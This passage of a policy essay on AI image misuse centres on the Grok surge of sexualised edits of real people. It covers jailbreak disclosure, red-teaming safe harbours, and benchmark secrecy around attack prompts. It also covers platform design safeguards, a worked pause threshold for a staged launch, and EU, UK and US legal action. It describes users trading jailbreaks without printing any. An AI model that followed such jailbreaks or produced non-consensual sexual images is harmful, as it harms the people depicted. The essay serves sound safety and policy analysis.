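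The rules on what counts as a flaw also matter. As the title of a 2025 study of AI companies' bounty and disclosure policies puts it, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. For example, Grok's image editor was working normally when it put strangers in bikinis. A programme that rewards only bug reports might reject a report about these images, although they harmed far more people than most bugs do.

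Researchers seem to respond quickly to what they can earn. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms who had reported software flaws. After the launch, when they had to compete with the firms' own use of Mythos, those who had worked only on these firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. Part of the fall may have begun before the launch. If AI companies similarly get better at finding their own jailbreaks, outside researchers may turn to smaller companies' chatbots, which probably need more testing.

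Many researchers need legal protection more than money. Hall and colleagues say that unclear and inconsistent policies still put people who study AI systems at risk. For example, X bans jailbreaking, so someone testing Grok's safeguards could lose their account just like someone trying to abuse Grok. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules.

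*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for better ways to handle flaws that outsiders find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in some detail. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.) Researchers would fill in a standard report and follow published rules on testing, and companies would offer them a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need it. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity threats.

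Such a centre would be useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. A researcher could send one report instead of finding the right contact at ten companies, and the centre could set a single publication date. But its large collection of working attacks would make it an attractive target for hackers and raise the question of who may subscribe. Companies that make downloadable models have good reason to see reports about their rivals' flaws, but people who want to exploit those flaws would also want access.

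### What jailbreak papers leave out

Academic researchers must also decide how much of an attack to publish. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 computer security papers (22%) mentioned disclosing flaws, and most of those used the term "responsible disclosure". Many of the other papers may have had no flaw to report, so leaving out disclosure wasn't necessarily irresponsible.

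*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, takes a cautious approach. It names the general strategies that worked against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but leaves out the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. The companies got no warning before publication, because the strategies were already well known.

That reasoning is questionable. A company may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that its latest model is vulnerable to it. Telling the company would have taken little effort, and the prompts were presumably more useful to its engineers than another description of a familiar strategy.

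*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends similar limits for a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks. It recommends keeping exact prompts, reusable templates and the code that automates attacks private, while giving authorised auditors secure access to them and to the models' answers and scores. Under its rules, the companies whose models are tested learn what kind of failure occurred but don't see the test prompts, because they could use them to train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. This makes sense for a benchmark, but a company trying to fix a flaw that people are already exploiting needs to see the prompt.

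Withholding details can also slow defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of papers on the security of language systems didn't provide usable code. It argues that defenders then have to rebuild each attack before they can protect against it, which may give criminals time to exploit the flaw.

The strength of that objection depends on the kind of detail published. Code for measuring whether a defence works helps defenders a lot and abusers very little. Publishing a prompt that works immediately on a popular chatbot mostly helps abusers, who may have no other source for it, whereas the company can get it privately. Giving prompts only to researchers who ask is a reasonable compromise, though it favours people at well-known institutions and depends on authors checking who is asking.

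### News reports as disclosure

A newspaper article about AI misuse is also a disclosure, and it may reach far more people than a research paper. Journalists can't always wait for a fix, because the company's failure to provide one may be the story. They can still choose which details to print, as guidelines on suicide reporting ask them to do with methods. Some details matter much more to a would-be imitator than to other readers:

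| Detail | Why other readers might need it | What an imitator gains |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the victims | To understand the harm | The idea, if it is new to them |
| The company and its response | To hold it responsible | The name of a system to try |
| The exact request or jailbreak | Rarely needed | The technique |
| Links to tools, guides or closed groups | Rarely needed | Help and somewhere to ask for more |
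| Altered pictures | Rarely needed | Proof that it works, at the victim's expense |
| Refusals and failed attempts | To judge how common success is | A reason not to bother |

A report on AI misuse can hide a jailbreak by leaving out its wording. This doesn't work for a plain request, which readers can recreate if they know the system and the nature of the abuse. The report would have to leave out one of those, and it would then be hard to hold anyone responsible.

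If only a few dozen people know about a misuse, a reporter could tell the company first and give it a day or two to respond, since it can change a hosted chatbot that quickly. Once millions of people have seen the requests on X, waiting protects hardly anyone, and an article that leads the company to act could prevent a great deal of abuse. A reporter who finds a technique in a closed group should be more careful, because an article could spread it from a few hundred people to the general public.

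Reporters should also be wary of making misuse look easier than it is, as the screenshots of the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot did. An article that gave the failure rate would have been more accurate and less inviting. If the chatbot now refuses the request, reporters should say so near the top of the story, before readers open the app to try it.

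## Design choices for AI deployments

The company that runs a chatbot can act before anyone finds a flaw, while researchers and journalists decide what to publish after one has been found. The company chooses who sees the chatbot's answers, where people can use it, and how many people get a new feature at once. All the evidence on how these choices affect misuse is indirect.

### Public replies and visible prompts

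A bot could send each answer only to the person who asked, with a button that posts it to the thread. Judging by the film-app trial, all uses of the bot would then spread much more slowly, including the harmless ones that attract new customers. The company could limit that loss by keeping text answers public and making only pictures of people private until the user posts them. A determined harasser would press the button anyway, so the private default would mostly affect people who ask on a whim.

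Companies can also hide the prompt. Requests to a reply bot are posts, so the company would have to move them to a private menu or message. A gallery like Midjourney's could leave prompts out. Hiding prompts would mainly hamper jailbreaks, but it would also make the gallery less useful to people who want to learn. The picture should still show the requester's account name, so that hiding the prompt doesn't protect abusers.

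### Other people's photographs

A social network can block bots from editing a photograph until the person who posted it allows it. In December 2025, X instead let users edit any photo on the site. With editing off, a harasser would have to save the picture, alter it elsewhere and post the result in the thread. Some would still do so, but onlookers could no longer join in by typing one sentence.

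People often post photographs of others, as when a school posts a team photo or a man posts a picture of his ex-wife, so the bot would still have to refuse to sexualise real people. The setting would also block some harmless edits, such as repairing a stranger's damaged family portrait. The bot could still answer questions about other people's posts. Nearly all mentions of Grok during the surge were replies to such posts, so banning the bot from those threads altogether would prevent most of its use.

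### Ranking and remixing

A social network can leave a bot's pictures in their threads but keep them out of recommendations. In an invented example, 10,000 abusive pictures get 44 views each and ten others get a million each, for a total of 10.44 million views. Limiting those ten to 10,000 views each would cut the total by 95%, to 540,000. Audiences were also very uneven in the Twitter data on reposting, so limiting a few widely seen posts could prevent more copying than deleting thousands of replies that few people see. This would not help a woman whose friends are among the 44 people who see an abusive picture of her. The network would also sometimes limit harmless pictures by mistake.

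If users remix one another's abusive videos, an AI company can trace and remove all the versions together, which it can't do with screenshots. The company could allow remixing except on videos of real people, although putting real people in videos was part of the appeal of an app like Sora.

### Staged release and limits on use

In a staged release, a company gives a new feature to a few people first and watches what they do with it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, recommend this even for models that a developer plans to offer for download, because the developer can fix problems before people have their own copies. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular downloadable video models, and none mentioned a staged release.

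A small trial can miss misuse that people join in only after seeing several others do it. If a company gives an AI feature to a random 1% of users, they will rarely see each other's requests, so this kind of misuse may not appear until the full launch. A trial that included everyone in a small country or in a few whole communities would be more informative, but those people would be the first to suffer any harm.

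Limiting how many pictures each user can make would probably have done little on X, where requesters in one collection averaged 2.4 pictures each. A daily limit on how many strangers can have the bot edit the same person's photographs might help more, since that would stop pile-ons. Charging for the feature reduces the number of users, but the company then earns money from the remaining misuse.

### Refusals, share links and logs

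A bot can refuse publicly in the thread, refuse privately to the person who asked, or not respond. The evidence from r/science and the hijackings is mixed on whether visible rules and failed attempts deter people. A public refusal also leaves the degrading request visible under the target's photograph. The company could hide the request, send the user a short refusal and publish figures on how often the bot refuses. Onlookers could then learn from the figures that such requests usually fail, without having to read them.

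Share links are easier to improve. A company can ask search engines not to list the pages, and let users cancel links or set an expiry date. Users lose almost nothing, because a friend with the link can still open the page. But the known leaks are mainly evidence of a privacy problem, and nobody has shown that they made misuse spread.

Logs are useful only if the company has enough staff to examine them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Logs also put users' privacy at risk, so a company might let approved researchers run searches that return only totals. At least, it could publish how many requests for sexual pictures of real people it granted and refused each month, counted the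 same way for its public and private versions. We could learn much of what we don't know about Grok's private app from these counts.

The table rates the evidence that each choice reduces AI misuse. "Moderate" means that randomised trials on behaviour other than AI misuse support the choice. "Weak" means that the support comes from case studies, simple counts or plausible reasoning.

| Choice | Main evidence | Strength | Main cost |
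|---|---|---|---|
| Keep results private until the user posts them | Trials with a film app and Facebook links | Moderate | Slower growth, and outsiders can't count misuse |
| Hide prompts | Midjourney users' experience | Weak | People learn less from each other |
| Require permission to edit someone's photograph | The Grok surge | Weak for total misuse, though it keeps the bot's pictures out of the target's thread | Some harmless edits |
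| Keep the bot's pictures out of recommendations | The music market experiment and Twitter reposts | Moderate for which examples catch on, weak for total misuse | Smaller audiences for some harmless pictures |
| Turn off remixing of real people | Complaints about Sora | Weak | A less appealing app |
| Release features in stages | Sudden surges on Tay and Grok | Weak | Delay |
| Limit pictures per user | Counts of Grok's requesters | Weak, and it suggests little benefit | Annoys heavy users |
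| Show refusals in public | Rules on r/science, hijackings and the Chevrolet chatbot | Weak and mixed | May teach ways round the rules |
| Keep share links out of search engines | Leaked Grok and ChatGPT chats | Weak for misuse, better for privacy | Almost none |
| Keep logs and let researchers search them | AI companies' reports on misuse | Weak | Privacy and staff time |

### Launching an image-editing bot

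Suppose a social network with 20 million users wants to add a bot that edits photographs when people tag it. The bot will edit only the requester's own photographs and those whose posters have allowed it, and it will refuse to sexualise real people. The network launches it first in a small country where it has 200,000 users, who make 20,000 edits a day. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

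A very large network in the EU may also have to send regulators a risk assessment before the launch. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the European Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok.

The network needs to decide in advance what will make it pause the bot. Each day, staff could check a random 1,000 edits and pause if at least five are abusive. The chance of finding exactly k abusive edits is roughly

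P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

where m is the average number that a sample of this size would contain. If one edit in 1,000 is abusive, m is 1 and the chance of finding five or more is 0.4%, so chance alone would trigger a pause about once every nine months. If the share rises to one in 100, m is 10 and there is a 97% chance that the network will pause the bot that day.

Staff should run this check every day. In the earlier Bass model example, the number of new misusers a day on the public interface rose about fifteenfold in the first week, so a weekly check could come far too late.

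A random sample will also miss rare but terrible cases. The network should pause immediately if staff confirm a single sexual image of a child, or complaints from, say, three different people in one day. Without confirmation, a few pranksters could shut down the bot with false complaints.

The pause should be automatic, because managers may hesitate if the misuse is bringing in traffic. It should also apply to the same feature in the network's private app, or people may continue the misuse there. Before restarting the bot, staff should test the fix against the requests that caused the pause and reworded versions of them. Someone who isn't responsible for the bot's growth should make the final decision to restart it.

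The network needs a stricter standard for expanding the trial than for continuing it. If one edit in 1,000 is abusive, there would be 20 abusive pictures a day in the small country but 2,000 across the whole network. If staff check 30,000 edits over a month and find no abuse, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. That could still mean up to 200 abusive pictures a day after the full launch. The company would have to either decide that the bot is worth that risk or keep improving it and check more edits.

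The network could also use the launch to run the missing experiment on visibility. It could randomly assign communities to have the bot answer in public or in private, then count the abusive requests in each group. If the bot reliably refuses those requests, no one will have to see an abusive picture. The experiment would show whether visible use encourages people to attempt abuse, but not how they react to seeing it succeed.

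### Stricter rules in public or the same rules everywhere

Some people want stricter safeguards on public interfaces, where onlookers copy misuse and a picture can humiliate someone in front of friends. Private chats also have more legitimate uses that strict rules would block, such as writing erotica or making pictures of a consenting partner. If most misusers are casual and learn from what they see, a company could prevent much of the harm by applying strict safeguards only to public interfaces.

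Others want the same safeguards on public and private interfaces. Private Grok produced far more explicit pictures than the public account, and a user can send a privately made picture to the target's whole school. Restricting only the public version may also move the abuse to where outsiders can't see it. AI Forensics makes a similar argument about criminal law. An EU directive asks countries to criminalise making a fake sexual image if the maker then makes it accessible to many people, but AI Forensics thinks making the image should be a crime in itself.

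The argument for using the same safeguards on public and private interfaces is stronger when the output can hurt someone other than the user. A rule against generating fake nude images of a woman in a public thread does little for her if the same company's private app will generate them. The audience matters more for swearing, dark jokes and fiction about invented adults, so it makes sense to be stricter about these in public. A company could therefore set the same minimum safeguards everywhere for pictures of real people and add further rules for public replies.

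Making outputs public by default also has a benefit, because outsiders can then measure the harm. Journalists and researchers could measure the Grok surge within days, while we still don't know how many abusive pictures people made in private. But publishing the pictures harms the people in them, and a platform can still obstruct researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for barring researchers from public data, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, a summary on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. Regulators could instead require companies to publish figures on private misuse, giving outsiders most of the same information without exposing anyone.

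### Safeguards inside the model

A company can most easily protect people on every interface by building safeguards into the model. For models that people download, this is almost the only option, because the developer can't control who sees the results. Kamachee and colleagues examined what happened when developers made different choices.

The researchers' main example is Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image models from Stability AI. The company trained the first version, released in 2022, on web data that included pornography, but filtered adult content out of the data for the second. On the model-sharing site Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 variants of version 1 that users had tagged as explicit, compared with 186 of version 2. A later model, SDXL, had 19,015 such variants, apparently after Stability AI went back to training on explicit material.

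These figures may overstate the filter's effect, because people made far fewer variants of version 2 overall. Version 1 had 0.49 variants with an explicit tag for every variant without one, and version 2 had 0.20. That implies about 76,000 ordinary variants of version 1 and only 930 of version 2. Explicit variants were about 200 times rarer for version 2, but ordinary ones were also about 80 times rarer, so explicit use fell by a factor of only about 2.4 relative to ordinary use. But the filter may have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity, since one Reddit user said that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make explicit pictures.

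The researchers found similar differences between video models. Alibaba's Wan accounted for 40% of search results for ten popular models in three explicit Reddit communities, compared with 16% in three ordinary ones. Alibaba had said that it filtered its training data, so such a claim from a developer isn't enough on its own. The researchers counted all explicit material because they couldn't tell how much was non-consensual.

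Grok's private generator, Imagine, seemed less of a problem by this measure because, relative to the other models, it featured more in ordinary discussions than in explicit ones. But Kamachee and colleagues collected these data in November 2025, a month before the surge on X. How people use a model now can be a poor guide to how they will use it after a company adds a new feature.

Kamachee and colleagues also reply to the objection that safeguards are pointless once other companies have released unprotected models. They argue that many abusers are teenagers with little technical skill, who won't all look for another tool. They compare this to online piracy, where one study concluded that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison seems reasonable for people who would ask a chatbot on a whim, but it is less convincing for the 4chan users who already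 run models on their own computers.

### European and British law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including illegal content and gender-based violence. In January 2026, AI Forensics argued that this requirement covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and apps. A company under pressure over X could therefore leave a harmful feature running on Grok's website. X and xAI had done roughly that earlier in the month, though we don't know whether the law was the reason.

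On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open in early December, when Vergnolle argued that X had defined its service too narrowly. X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, but Vergnolle concludes that it should have done so, because Grok is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave chatbots out of their reports. Even then, the reports may not cover pictures that people make on Grok's website and never post on X.

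A chatbot can also come under the stricter rules because of its own size. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has classed ChatGPT as large enough for extra duties, even though people mostly use it in private. In early December 2026, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The ban should in principle apply whether or not anyone else sees the images. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the existing ones.

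Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* says that the Act covers a chatbot that is part of a social network. But on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that it couldn't investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images. The Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with each other, if they come from an internet search or if they are pornographic. For pornographic pictures, the company's duty is to check users' ages. On 6 February, it became illegal in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A person could therefore commit a crime in a private chat, and Ofcom could be unable to investigate the company whose chatbot made the picture.

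Ofcom had the power to investigate X and opened a case on 12 January. Nine months later it still hadn't issued provisional findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October.

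In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. These measures concern sharing, so they don't cover images that people make in a private chat. Parliament has started to address this gap. In April, a minister told MPs that the government was taking a power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots such as Grok, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the new law also requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again. But Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the law only lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act, so the gap will remain until they do.

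### Lawsuits in the United States

Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection laws. The lawsuits depend partly on what the companies told the public, so they can cover both the public and private versions of Grok. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who hadn't consented.

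According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that X misled people in January when it announced limits on editing pictures of real people, because users could still make such images in the standalone app and on the website. Virginia also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks, and that limiting image generation to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If it wins on the first claim, companies will have a good reason to check their private versions before announcing that they have fixed a public one.

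xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. It said that the people who try to make such images should be prosecuted. It had already sued a user in July 2026. Legal action may deter people who make hundreds of images or sell jailbreaks, but it is a poor answer to the surge on X, where thousands of people made a few pictures each just by asking.
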